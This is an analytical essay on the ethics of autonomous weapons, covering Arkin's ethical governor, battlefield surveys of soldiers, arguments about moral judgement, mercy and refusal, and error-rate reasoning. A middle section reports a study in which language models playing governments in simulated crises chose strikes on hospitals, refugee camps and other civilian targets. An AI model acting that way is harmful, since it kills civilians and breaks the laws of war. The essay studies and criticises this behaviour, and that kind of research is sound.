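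What counts as too high depends on how important the target is. The prototype used this scale, in which collateral damage means incidental harm to civilians and their property:

| Military importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin's team made these values up for the demonstration, but the scale shows how little of the proportionality judgement the machine would make. People decide how important a target is, how many deaths count as "low", and how much harm each level of importance can justify, while the machine does the arithmetic. Level 5 rules out no category of collateral damage, so a commander who rated every target 5 would disable most of the test.

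### A convoy beside a hospital

In one of the team's simulations, a drone carrying Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy inside a kill zone. A hospital is a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building is to the north, and a parked taxi is to the south. The control software proposes an attack.

The governor finds no prohibition against attacking the convoy itself, and the order to attack enemy convoys requires an attack. Targets in this area have an importance of 2, so only low collateral damage is acceptable. The prototype gives a Hellfire a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy and the bomb a 90% chance, so it tries the bomb first.

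From some release positions, the bomb would damage the hospital, which the laws of war prohibit. From others, it would damage the apartment building, which is too much harm for a target of this importance. The software searches until it finds a position that leaves both buildings intact. Anyone in the taxi might die, but that is within the limit, so the governor lets the drone attack.

A pilot in a hurry would probably consider far fewer positions, so this is an advantage. But the software searches through weapons and positions, not times to attack. A careful officer might wait for the taxi to leave or for the convoy to move away from the buildings. Engineers could add waiting as an option, but they would have to think of it beforehand.

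The choice of measurements matters too. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb can damage buildings within 500 feet and injure or kill civilians within 2,000 feet. The rule that protected the apartment building used the 500-foot distance. The software also counted likely civilian casualties, but a real drone would need to know roughly how many people were nearby to do this accurately.

In another simulation, enemy soldiers gather for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the drone's attack because it classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark. If the soldiers had held the funeral in an ordinary field, that rule would not have stopped the drone.

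Both simulations begin after the drone has confidently identified the enemy. Arkin's team acknowledged that this was a major assumption, though they expected robots to make such identifications eventually. Writing a rule against attacking civilians is much easier than telling whether a man digging beside a road at night is repairing a pipe or burying a bomb. The governor relies on other software for that, and if that software mistakes a civilian for an enemy, the governor could apply its rules correctly and still permit an attack on him.

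### Guilt scores and checkboxes

The design also has a component for learning from mistakes. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, describe a prototype that uses guilt to alter a robot's behaviour as it operates. The software calculates guilt as a number, using a mathematical model that Arkin took from research on human emotions. The robot feels nothing, but that doesn't matter for Arkin's purposes if the robot behaves better after doing harm.

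The adaptor can also change the robot's written rules, but Arkin and colleagues would allow this only between missions and would require the system to tell the operator of every change. They also advised against using neural-network-style learning in any of the ethical components, because people need to be able to inspect the rules. This advice covers only the ethical components. If a neural network identifies the targets, an engineer can read the rule against shooting civilians but may not be able to find out why the network classified a particular farmer as a soldier.

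Before a mission, a program called the responsibility adviser shows the operator every obligation that could lead the robot to kill, with an explanation and a justification. The operator has to tick a box for each one. The adviser also checks the operator's training and shows how ethicists have judged similar missions. The robot can refuse an unlawful order, and only a human can override a prohibition, after accepting responsibility for doing so.

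The adviser would make it harder for an operator to claim ignorance afterwards, but people routinely tick boxes without reading the text. Whether ticking a box makes it fair to blame the operator for what the robot does is a separate question.

At the time of the project, it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the system. More recently, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues returned to the convoy scenario in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They now plan to test weapons, whatever software they run, by simulating many variations of a mission and scoring each weapon's behaviour. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it barely complies with the law, and higher numbers mean it does better. A letter can be added for doing more than the law requires, such as an A for deliberately minimising civilian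 harm. These tests could provide some of the evidence that Arkin's argument needs, if the simulated civilians behave enough like real ones.

### Fear, revenge and self-preservation

Machines programmed with a perfect set of rules for war would follow them better than soldiers only if soldiers sometimes broke those rules. Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that soldiers often do, for reasons that needn't affect machines.

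The most persuasive of these reasons is self-preservation. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores the signal to stop. The driver may be a suicide bomber, or may have bad brakes or a child in labour on the back seat. A soldier who waits to find out may die, but if a robot waits and the driver is a bomber, the army loses a robot rather than a soldier.

Another reason is that robots need not have the anger that may make a soldier who has just watched a friend die want revenge on the nearest village. Arkin also points to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Machines could also combine information from more sensors than a person can follow, and could report war crimes committed by the soldiers beside them.

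These are mostly claims about how engineers could build machines. Arkin and colleagues admit that nobody can guarantee that a robot will put civilians' lives above its own survival. An army with a few very expensive robots might well program them to protect themselves. The robots might also have to protect people. If soldiers are behind the robot at the checkpoint, waiting could get them killed, and much of the time pressure returns.

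Removing the soldier's motives also leaves other people's motives in place. Arkin lists many reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, the pressure of combat, genocide, looting and the belief that terror will help to win. The last three are often the policy of whoever is in charge. A government that wants to destroy a village can write an obligation to attack it and delete the prohibition that would block the attack. The governor therefore does little to restrain an army unless that army wants to obey the law and is worried about lapses.

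### What American troops in Iraq reported

Much of Arkin's recent evidence about soldiers comes from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). According to Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007), the Army's researchers questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. They asked about battlefield ethics for the first time in this series of surveys.

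About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, when it wasn't necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels, and so were those who had seen a lot of combat. Arkin also notes that 17% of the troops agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. The table gives some of the other answers, from Arkin's summary and the Associated Press report on the survey.

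| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would allow torture to get important information from insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

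These answers are alarming, but they don't describe the average American soldier. Officials told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat. The answers are also self-reported. Some troops may have hidden what they did, and each decided for themselves whether kicking someone had been "necessary".

The published figures also differ somewhat, though both sets support Arkin's general point. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, later tabulated answers from the same 1,320 soldiers. In their table, 13% had damaged property unnecessarily, which is more than the 10% the Army gave for all mistreatment by soldiers and Marines. Only 44% would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, whereas Arkin's figure implies about 55%.

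More seriously, the reported figures on conduct cover insults, damaged property, and hitting or kicking, but not how often soldiers wrongly shot civilians. Soldiers' attitudes may not predict this either, since one who respects civilians might still panic at a checkpoint. The survey is reasonable evidence that anger and heavy combat go together with misconduct, which supports Arkin's explanation of why soldiers break the rules. But it doesn't provide an error rate to compare with a machine's.

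It also doesn't show that soldiers can't improve. Arkin concludes that expecting normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle seems unrealistic, even with training. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq whose leaders led 60- to 90-minute discussions based on clips from war films such as *Platoon*. They compared 397 soldiers who answered the questions before the training with 421 who answered them about three months afterward.

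The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant rose from 41.6% to 64.4%. Hitting and kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, though that drop could be due to chance.

The study had no control group, and soldiers who had recently heard their commanders talk about ethics may have known what answers they wanted. But Warner and colleagues found that behaviour tended to get worse the longer soldiers had been in Iraq, so time alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. If an hour or so of discussion helped even half as much as it seemed to, the fair comparison for a future robot is a well-trained soldier rather than the average respondent in 2006.

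### Language models that bombed hospitals

Arkin worked with explicit rules, before language models could write a page of reasoning about a proposed attack. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested what three such models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, would do in a war by running each through 30 simulated crises.

In each crisis, the same model played all six imaginary countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The menu included five strikes on military targets and five on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armies. The other five strikes were on plainly civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

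| Model | Crises with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per crisis (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) |

Every model attacked civilians in some of the crises. The confidence intervals are wide, and the only statistically significant difference in the average number of strikes was between Gemini and LLaMA. Drinkall also used casualty figures from real attacks to estimate the harm from each civilian or dual-use strike. The average rose from 16.5 expected casualties in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models' strikes became more harmful to civilians as the crises went on.

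Civilian strikes were rarer than the percentages suggest. Six countries choosing three actions a turn for 14 turns would take 252 actions, so even LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4% of the total. Choosing at random from the menu would have produced 42 civilian strikes. A low rate would not excuse them, though, because a general who bombed a refugee camp in one decision out of a hundred would still be a war criminal.

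Drinkall is careful about what the experiment can show. Half the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to use force. No human officers played the same crises, so the results can't show whether they would have done better. The models played governments rather than aiming weapons, so the test is more relevant to software that advises commanders than to a drone. Newer models have since replaced all three, and these figures are not estimates of how current models would behave.

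The models in the experiment bombed civilians even though they were not under fire and had no dead friends to avenge. This undermines one version of Arkin's argument, that a machine will behave well in war as long as it has no fear or anger. Human writing is full of revenge and escalation, and a model trained on it may reproduce the reasoning behind them without the emotion.

Arkin never claimed that a lack of emotion was enough, so his design includes a governor. A governor with a rule against the five civilian strikes would have blocked them in every crisis. But this would have been easy because the menu labelled the hospital as a hospital, whereas a drone would have to identify one from its sensor data.

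### A question no computer can always answer

Some critics argue that a reliably moral machine is mathematically impossible. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, imagine an engineer with a criminal past who delivers software to control a railway switch. The engineer may have reformed, or may have hidden an instruction that will one day send a train into a group of workers.

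A robot has the complete code and as much time as it needs. It should detain the engineer if the code could ever cause the crash, and otherwise let the engineer go. The code determines the right answer, but Englert and colleagues prove that no robot controlled by a computer program can answer correctly for every piece of software the engineer might deliver.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes a program's code as input and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. The contrary program then runs forever if the prediction is that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When given its own code, the contrary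 program therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong in this case, so it cannot exist.

Finding out whether a program will ever reach a particular instruction, such as the one that causes the crash, poses the same difficulty. Even if the engineer promises that the software always finishes quickly, the robot would still have to consider infinitely many possible inputs.

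The proof is sound, but it has very little bearing on weapons in practice. It shows that the robot must fail on some programs, but the robot could still succeed on every program that anyone actually writes for a railway. Englert and colleagues call their situation artificial and make no claim about whether a human guard could do better. People who check code by hand certainly miss things.

Deciding whether to fire also differs from the railway robot's problem. Arkin's governor checks a limited list of true-or-false statements, which a computer can always finish. A weapon that can't establish that a target is lawful can also hold its fire. The railway robot has no such safe option, because it wrongs somebody if it detains an innocent engineer or frees a guilty one.

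The result does matter a little for testing. No general method can determine, for every weapon's software, whether it will ever fire when it shouldn't. But engineers can keep the part that authorises firing small and simple enough to check, as Arkin tried to do. That part may still receive false information about the world, but this is a problem of perception, unrelated to the halting problem. The proof also doesn't settle whether anyone can write down everything that matters to the decision to fire.

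### When a lower error rate means more deaths

Even if future tests show that robots make fewer mistakes than soldiers, whether this saves lives will depend on how much the army uses the robots.

Suppose soldiers on patrol meet 1,000 civilians during a campaign and wrongly shoot 4% of them, killing 40 people. The army replaces the soldiers with robots that have half the error rate. If the robots meet the same 1,000 civilians, they kill 20 people instead of 40. But robots don't get tired, and no soldier dies when one is destroyed, so the army sends out more patrols. The robots meet 3,000 civilians, wrongly shoot 2% of them and kill 60.

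These numbers are invented, but in general the number of wrongful deaths is the number of civilians encountered multiplied by the error rate. Robots that halve the error rate will still wrongfully kill more civilians than soldiers do if they encounter more than twice as many. Arkin lists lower cost, longer endurance and faster attacks among the military benefits of robots, and all of these are reasons to use them more.

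More patrols could also save lives. If the army would otherwise have shelled the area and killed 100 civilians, 60 deaths is an improvement. Any assessment of the robots has to compare them with what the army would have done without them. A commander who has already decided to send one patrol should look mainly at the error rate, while a government deciding whether to buy 10,000 robots needs to consider the total number of deaths.

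An error rate can mislead in other ways. A robot that never fires kills no civilians but is useless to an army. Lowering the certainty required before it fires will let it hit more of the enemy but usually more civilians too. In the example, if there were only 60 fighters among the 3,000 civilians, and the robots killed every fighter and spared 98% of the civilians, half the dead would be civilians.

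Robots that run the same software make the same mistakes. If one of them mistakes a farmer's irrigation pipe for a rocket launcher, all the others may do the same until somebody notices. A soldier's mistake is less likely to be repeated across a whole army at the same time. But engineers can correct every robot at once by updating the shared software, which training cannot do for soldiers.

Arkin reported that in an online opinion survey his team ran as part of the Army project, 66% of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. The typical respondent was a young, educated man who liked technology, so this probably didn't reflect a simple dislike of robots. One reason to agree with them is that if robots meet three times as many civilians as soldiers would have, they need an error rate below 1.33%, a third of the soldiers' 4%, to save any lives overall.

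## Moral judgement, mercy and refusal in the decision to fire

Comparing error rates requires a standard for what counts as an error, and armies usually use the law. But a killing can be lawful and still wrong, and a soldier who sees this may hold fire when the rules permit a shot. Some critics of autonomous weapons think nobody could program this judgement. Others care more about the soldier's freedom not to fire, even when ordered to.

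### The argument that nobody can codify moral judgement

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made the best-known argument about judgement in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They wanted an objection that better engineering could not answer, unlike complaints about poor sensors. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) summarises the argument roughly as follows:

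1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that somebody could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues turn this into an objection to using the weapons by adding a premise from just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how people may fight. They hold that whoever fights must be a moral agent. Wood would reply that this rule applies to combatants, not weapons.

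Purves and colleagues spend little time on the first premise, which they take to follow from programmers writing step-by-step instructions. They support the second mainly by drawing on other philosophers. John McDowell argued in 1979 that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". Even a carefully written moral code will eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. "Keep your promises" is a good rule until keeping one means leaving an injured stranger at the roadside. Adding "except in emergencies" helps, but somebody still has to decide what counts as an emergency.

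Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement involves general principles at all. On this view, known as moral particularism, the same fact can count in favour of one act and against another. The pleasure people would take in a joke is usually a reason to tell it, but the pleasure a crowd would take in a public hanging is no reason to hold one.

Many philosophers who do believe in moral principles accept a weaker claim than Dancy's, that applying principles takes judgement. John Stuart Mill thought nobody could write rules of conduct that needed no exceptions. W. D. Ross thought that when two duties conflict, a person can only study the situation and form an opinion about which matters more. The weaker claim is much easier to believe, and it is enough to create a problem for a robot that relies on a rulebook.

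The link to machines comes from Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people rely on. An experienced soldier may sense that a street is too quiet without being able to say how quiet it should be. Purves and colleagues do not settle what moral judgement requires instead of rules. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit together. They think a programmed machine could have none of these, however advanced it became.

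### A girl with two goats

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on American policy for autonomous weapons, describes a case that seems to support them. In 2004, his sniper team was on a mountaintop on the Afghan border, watching routes that Taliban fighters might be using. A farmer spotted the soldiers early in the morning, according to Freethink, and they expected fighters to come up and attack. Instead, a girl of five or six came out of the village with two goats.

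She walked in a loop around the team and kept glancing at them. The soldiers realised she had a radio and was reporting their position to the Taliban. Drone Wars UK's *Book review* says that the laws of war made her an enemy combatant whom the soldiers were allowed to shoot. More strictly, she was probably a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, but the rule of distinction allows attacks on such people too and makes no exception for age. The soldiers did not shoot her, and hardly anyone would say they should have.

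A weapon that attacked everyone it identified as scouting for the enemy would have killed her. If an assessor counted only unlawful killings as errors, her death would not have raised the weapon's error rate.

The case shows that a weapon should not attack everyone the law allows it to attack, but not that morality is uncodifiable. The rule "never fire at a child" would have saved the girl, and an engineer could easily write it, though recognising a child from the air is harder. McDowell would answer that this rule will fail in some other case, perhaps when a twelve-year-old drives a truck full of explosives towards a crowded hospital. The engineer can add an exception for that, but it will probably need exceptions of its own. Each time, a person has to notice that the rule has failed before anyone can correct it, which suggests that people's judgement does not come from the rules. No single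 example can settle whether the rule would ever stop needing exceptions.

For a weapon, though, a rule that wrongly permits an attack is worse than one that wrongly forbids it. A child may die in the first case, whereas in the second the army may lose an opportunity or have to send someone else to stop the truck. Rules could therefore summarise morality very poorly and still be cautious enough to permit few wrongful killings.

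### Learning without written principles

Philosophical Disquisitions rejects the first premise because a machine can learn from sample cases, as the drone's language model did, without anyone writing down moral principles for it. Copying the workings of a human brain in software is another possibility, though it was still very remote when the piece appeared.

I think this is a serious weakness in the argument, because "instructions" can mean two different things. A neural network does run on step-by-step instructions, but they are for multiplying and adding numbers, and none refers to children or surrender. Even if Dancy is right that no list of moral principles captures good judgement, it doesn't follow that no program could exercise it. Arandjelović adds in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’* that human interpretation is also mechanical, in the sense that brains obey the laws of physics.

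Arandjelović also attributes moral judgement's resistance to codification to human inconsistency. The same person judges similar cases differently, and people disagree with one another. Rejecting machines on these grounds demands more of them than of soldiers. This explanation is partly right, since no set of rules could match everybody's conflicting verdicts. But McDowell's claim is about what a good person would see in each situation, and that person's verdicts might be consistent and still too varied to fit a code.

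Inconsistency is also a problem for teaching a machine from examples. To teach a weapon when to spare a lawful target, an army would need many cases in which someone had judged whether firing was right. Officers would disagree, and the weapon would learn a blend of their opinions. That might be tolerable for common situations, but it would be less useful for rare ones, such as a small girl with a radio, because few armies have many examples of them.

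Two of the three philosophers who made the 2015 argument later made a more modest claim. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) raises the concern that programming machines to make moral decisions reliably will be very difficult, whether or not the machines are conscious. A machine without consciousness will probably lack capacities that people use in moral decisions, such as empathy. A conscious machine may have moral claims of its own, which is also the worry behind Zárdai's dilemma. The claim that such programming is very difficult is easier to defend than the claim that it is impossible, but engineers might overcome the difficulty.

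Wood and Rebera defend a version of the older argument that also applies to learned systems. They say that nobody could train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. Their example is the "naked soldier", which the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. A sniper aims at an enemy soldier, then sees that the soldier is taking a bath or just enjoying the sun. The soldier is still a lawful target, but many soldiers in the sniper's position have not wanted to shoot. Wood and Rebera point out that something important can stop people even when they were not looking for it.

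An ordinary target classifier that has learned only to tell soldiers from civilians cannot register that one of the soldiers is in the bath. But a more general model could describe the bath in detail, so the example does not show that a machine must overlook it. Soldiers' training does not cover every factor that could matter either. The important test for both people and machines is how well they cope with situations unlike those they trained on.

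Wood and Rebera have a better point about opacity: neither users nor developers can see how a large learned system gets from its input to its output. Suppose a weapon holds its fire when it detects the man in the bath. It may have learned that bathing people are vulnerable, or it may only have failed to find a uniform. If it only looks for uniforms, it will shoot a bather who is wearing his uniform cap. Engineers could test for this mistake once they had thought of it, but Wood and Rebera worry about the cases nobody has thought of.

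### Leaving the judgement to the commander

Burri (2018) argues in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* that a targeting decision is not morally flawed merely because a machine made it. In a reply that Arandjelović quotes, Burri answers the codifiability argument without addressing whether machines can exercise moral judgement. Burri holds that it is enough for a conscientious officer to use machines only where they can identify "sufficient conditions for the morally permissible infliction of lethal harm".

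A condition is "sufficient" if an attack is permissible whenever the condition holds, even if attacks are also permissible in some cases where it doesn't. Suppose a navy sends out a weapon with the rule "attack anything that sounds like this class of submarine, inside this patch of ocean, before Friday". The rule would miss most lawful targets in the war and would be useless in a town. But if only enemy submarines make that sound in that patch of ocean, following the rule may never produce a wrongful attack. An officer can write such a rule without codifying all of morality, by finding a situation simple enough for a crude test to be safe.

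Some military projects fit this description fairly well. *Much Ado About Killer Robots* (Leveringhaus, 2013) gives the example of Taranis, a British stealth aircraft then in development, which would track radar stations by their signals and destroy them without an operator's help. A radar signal is a much clearer sign of a military target than anything a person wears or carries.

I think Burri's reply rebuts the claim that a weapon must have moral judgement before anyone may use it. It does not show that judgement is unnecessary, because the officer has to use a good deal of it before the launch. The officer also has to predict who will be near the target when the weapon strikes. A radar station may have only its crew around it at dawn, but by noon a girl may have led her goats up the hill to graze. The longer the weapon searches and the wider the area, the more the officer has to foresee.

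The sea is not always a simple environment either. In a later chapter, *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) asks what assurance anyone can give that an autonomous submarine will not mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. If that is a real possibility, launching the submarine would violate Burri's own condition. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that unreliability should affect how, when and where armies use these weapons but does not support any blanket conclusion about them. The reply therefore gives an army a reason to use autonomous weapons against radar stations and submarines in the right conditions, but very little support for sending a loitering munition over a city to look for fighters.

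It also covers only whether an attack is permissible. Shooting the man in the bath is permissible, at least in law, so the reluctance many people feel about it needs a different explanation.

### Mercy towards a lawful target

Leveringhaus did not always object to machines that select targets. The 2013 article argued that the whole point of a military is that its members do not choose their own targets, and that an autonomous weapon, like a soldier, attacks what other people have told it to attack. In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016), Leveringhaus still held that such weapons carry out their programmers' decisions, but now argued that replacing human agency in war with artificial agency is bad.

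In the 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus explains that a soldier with orders to kill can still refuse when the moment comes, and says that soldiers have often declined to engage the enemy. On this account, an autonomous weapon has agency only in the limited sense that it responds to its surroundings and changes them. Once it has selected a person who fits its instructions, it attacks. Because no human is involved when the weapon fires, no one can revise the decision to kill. The legal scholar Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, also connects human control over weapons with the importance of choice.

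Leveringhaus argues that there can be moral reasons to revise the decision to kill an enemy soldier, even though enemy soldiers have no right against being attacked on the usual view of war. Rights are only part of morality, and pity, empathy and mercy can all be reasons to spare someone whom one is permitted to kill. Many soldiers who die in war have done nothing in particular except be in the wrong place. A sniper who lets the bather finish his bath does something good that nobody could have demanded.

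A veteran's story on the military website SOFREP gives a more awkward example. Soldiers at an outpost in Iraq knew a six-year-old they called the Flower Girl, who brought them flowers in return for candy and hugs. During firefights she sometimes carried ammunition across the street to the people shooting at them. The rules of engagement allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but none of them did. This is one person's account and may be embellished, but it is easy to believe.

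It also shows that mercy protects people unevenly. The soldiers knew this girl and liked her. They might also have spared a six-year-old stranger, but a sullen boy of fifteen doing the same job would probably have had worse chances. People feel more pity for those they know and those who resemble them, so an army that relies on pity will show it unfairly. Mercy can also get other people killed. The man in the bath may kill one of the sniper's friends the next day, and Scharre's team left the girl with the goats free to go on telling the Taliban where they were.

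Engineers could try to build some of this mercy into a weapon with a rule such as "do not attack anyone who is bathing". The enemy might then protect its guns by placing bathtubs beside them. A sniper's discretion is harder to exploit because nobody knows in advance when the sniper will use it. It is also odd to call the weapon merciful when an engineer decided months earlier to spare a certain type of person. But the rule would still save the bather's life, so the oddity does not seem a strong reason to leave it out.

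Leveringhaus considers the objection that modern weapons have already removed most opportunities for mercy. In the Kosovo war, NATO's bomber pilots flew at 15,000 feet and never saw the people they killed. Leveringhaus accepts that this makes many existing weapons more troubling than people usually assume, but says that the pilot still had to decide whether to press the button.

That reply is not quite enough, because whoever launches an autonomous weapon must also decide whether to press a button. The difference is what can happen afterwards. A bomb dropped from 15,000 feet lands in about half a minute, and the pilot has at least chosen the place, whereas a munition that searches for six hours can come across people and situations that nobody had in mind at launch. The argument from human agency is therefore much stronger against long, open-ended searches, where Burri's officer would also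 find it hardest to foresee everything, than against short attacks on a known place.

Leveringhaus treats the loss of human agency as a pro tanto objection to autonomous weapons, a reason against using them that stronger reasons can outweigh. A large reduction in deaths might outweigh it. Leveringhaus says the humanitarian gains must be high but does not say how high. A sensible first step would be to ask how much mercy the people being replaced could show. Artillery crews rarely see the people they shell, so replacing them would remove very little mercy, much less than replacing snipers, who watch their targets for minutes or hours.

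### Refusing to fire on a crowd

A soldier may choose whether to spare a lawful target, but has a duty to refuse an order to shoot peaceful protesters. During the 2011 uprising in Egypt, the army made clear that it would not fire on the protesters who wanted President Hosni Mubarak to leave office. An opinion piece republished by Formosa Deportiva argues that this made his fall certain. Killer robots would have had no qualms about firing, and with them Mubarak might have stayed in power.

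Nobody can know what would have happened with robots. The army refused as an institution, and its generals had their own interests. If the same generals had controlled the robots, they could have chosen not to deploy them. The generals' power to refuse Mubarak may have done more to stop the killing than the conscience of each soldier in the square.

The general worry still holds, because it depends on how many people a ruler needs. To put down a large uprising with rifles, a ruler needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and any of them might refuse or change sides. With autonomous weapons, the ruler needs the people who launch, program and maintain them, a much smaller group that is easier to fill with loyalists. The argument requires only the observation that people sometimes disobey, not a theory of moral judgement. It also mostly concerns repression, which the Geneva negotiations do not cover.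 The same opinion piece complains that the report governments agreed there in September 2026 is limited to war.

One response is to build weapons that can refuse orders. University of Southern Denmark's *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* notes that Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that a weapon that could refuse would be less objectionable. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, the law scholars Grimal and Pollard consider whether future machines should refuse orders that are plainly unlawful, or even ones that merely seem unethical. The idea is plausible, since Arkin's design already included refusal of unlawful orders.

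A refusal built into software lasts only as long as the people who control the software want it to. Mubarak could not change the soldiers' consciences, but a government can reprogram a weapon it owns. A foreign manufacturer could lock the refusal rules so that the buyer could not remove them, and this might protect a crowd. But few armies would want to depend on weapons that a foreign company had programmed to disobey them.

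### The same freedom permits atrocity

The freedom that lets a soldier refuse an order to fire also lets him fire against orders. Leveringhaus, discussing compensation, recounts the case of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation, went on a shooting rampage and was later charged with murdering 17 civilians. An autonomous weapon that kept to its assigned area and target list would not have done this. The Egyptian army's restraint also proved unreliable. Its soldiers killed more than 20 protesters in Cairo in October 2011, months after the army had refused to fire for Mubarak.

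Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* sides with Arkin and argues that the frequency of war crimes is a reason to welcome autonomous weapons. On this view, if human freedom leads to more massacres than acts of mercy, people should be glad to have less of that freedom.

This objection is not a strong one, because armies do not have to choose between complete human freedom and none. They can preserve the freedom not to kill, which is the freedom Leveringhaus values, while restricting the freedom to kill. Suppose a gun fires only if a soldier pulls the trigger and the software finds no rule against the shot. The soldier can still spare the man in the bath, and the software can block a soldier who wants to murder a family, though it would not have stopped Bales from picking up an ordinary rifle.

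Requiring both the soldier and the software to agree could also reduce ordinary mistakes. If a soldier would wrongly agree to shoot 4% of civilians, the software would wrongly agree to shoot 2%, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about only 0.08%, or 8 civilians in 10,000. In practice their mistakes would often be related, because the soldier may approve whatever the software suggests, or both may rely on the same false report. Requiring both approvals is also slower and would mean failing to fire on more of the enemy, so an army in a hard fight would be tempted to drop one of them.

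### A mistaken engagement in Afghanistan

Several sources of information can agree and all be wrong, as Ray Ramos discovered in August 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a Ranger platoon through the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. The Rangers had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken several casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking them and closing in. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it.

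Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet wounded and nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

Purves and colleagues would call this an empirical mistake, meaning a mistake about the facts. They distinguish empirical mistakes from practical ones, such as firing too late, and from moral ones, and they concede that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Moral sensitivity could not have helped Ramos, who had no reason to doubt the snipers' reports. Ramos acknowledges that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have helped. It might also have spared the Ranger whom the ricochet nearly blinded.

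Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the difficulty with invented numbers. A soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and misreads the battlefield, so he selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. A machine with no moral understanding does so 5% of the time. Given those error rates, it is hard to insist on sending the soldier. Purves and colleagues respond mainly with a separate objection, that the machine would not act for the right reasons even when it chose correctly.

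Ramos still wants a person to decide whether to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. Soldiers interpret such scenes by considering intent, context and social cues, while a computer compares pixels with statistical patterns. Ramos thinks more data and computing power will not eliminate this difference.

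That is a prediction about technology. The mistake in Khowst is not evidence for it, because an experienced officer with elite troops made that mistake, and a machine with the same reports would probably have done the same. The street scenes are better evidence, since they show how much a soldier has to infer from very little, but they also show that the task is hard for anyone, and soldiers get it wrong too. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. Burri's officer could use them with a clear conscience in much the same places.

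Ramos had also been fighting for 20 hours. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and too many decisions can use up. They imagine a commander who is coping with an enemy build-up but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. By default, they think she should not use opaque systems, and should first look for more predictable software or subordinates who can help. If neither is available, she may hand some tasks to opaque systems to preserve her judgement for the rest. She could let them analyse surveillance data, or run the whole process of finding and attacking a narrow class of targets, such as incoming missiles and drones.

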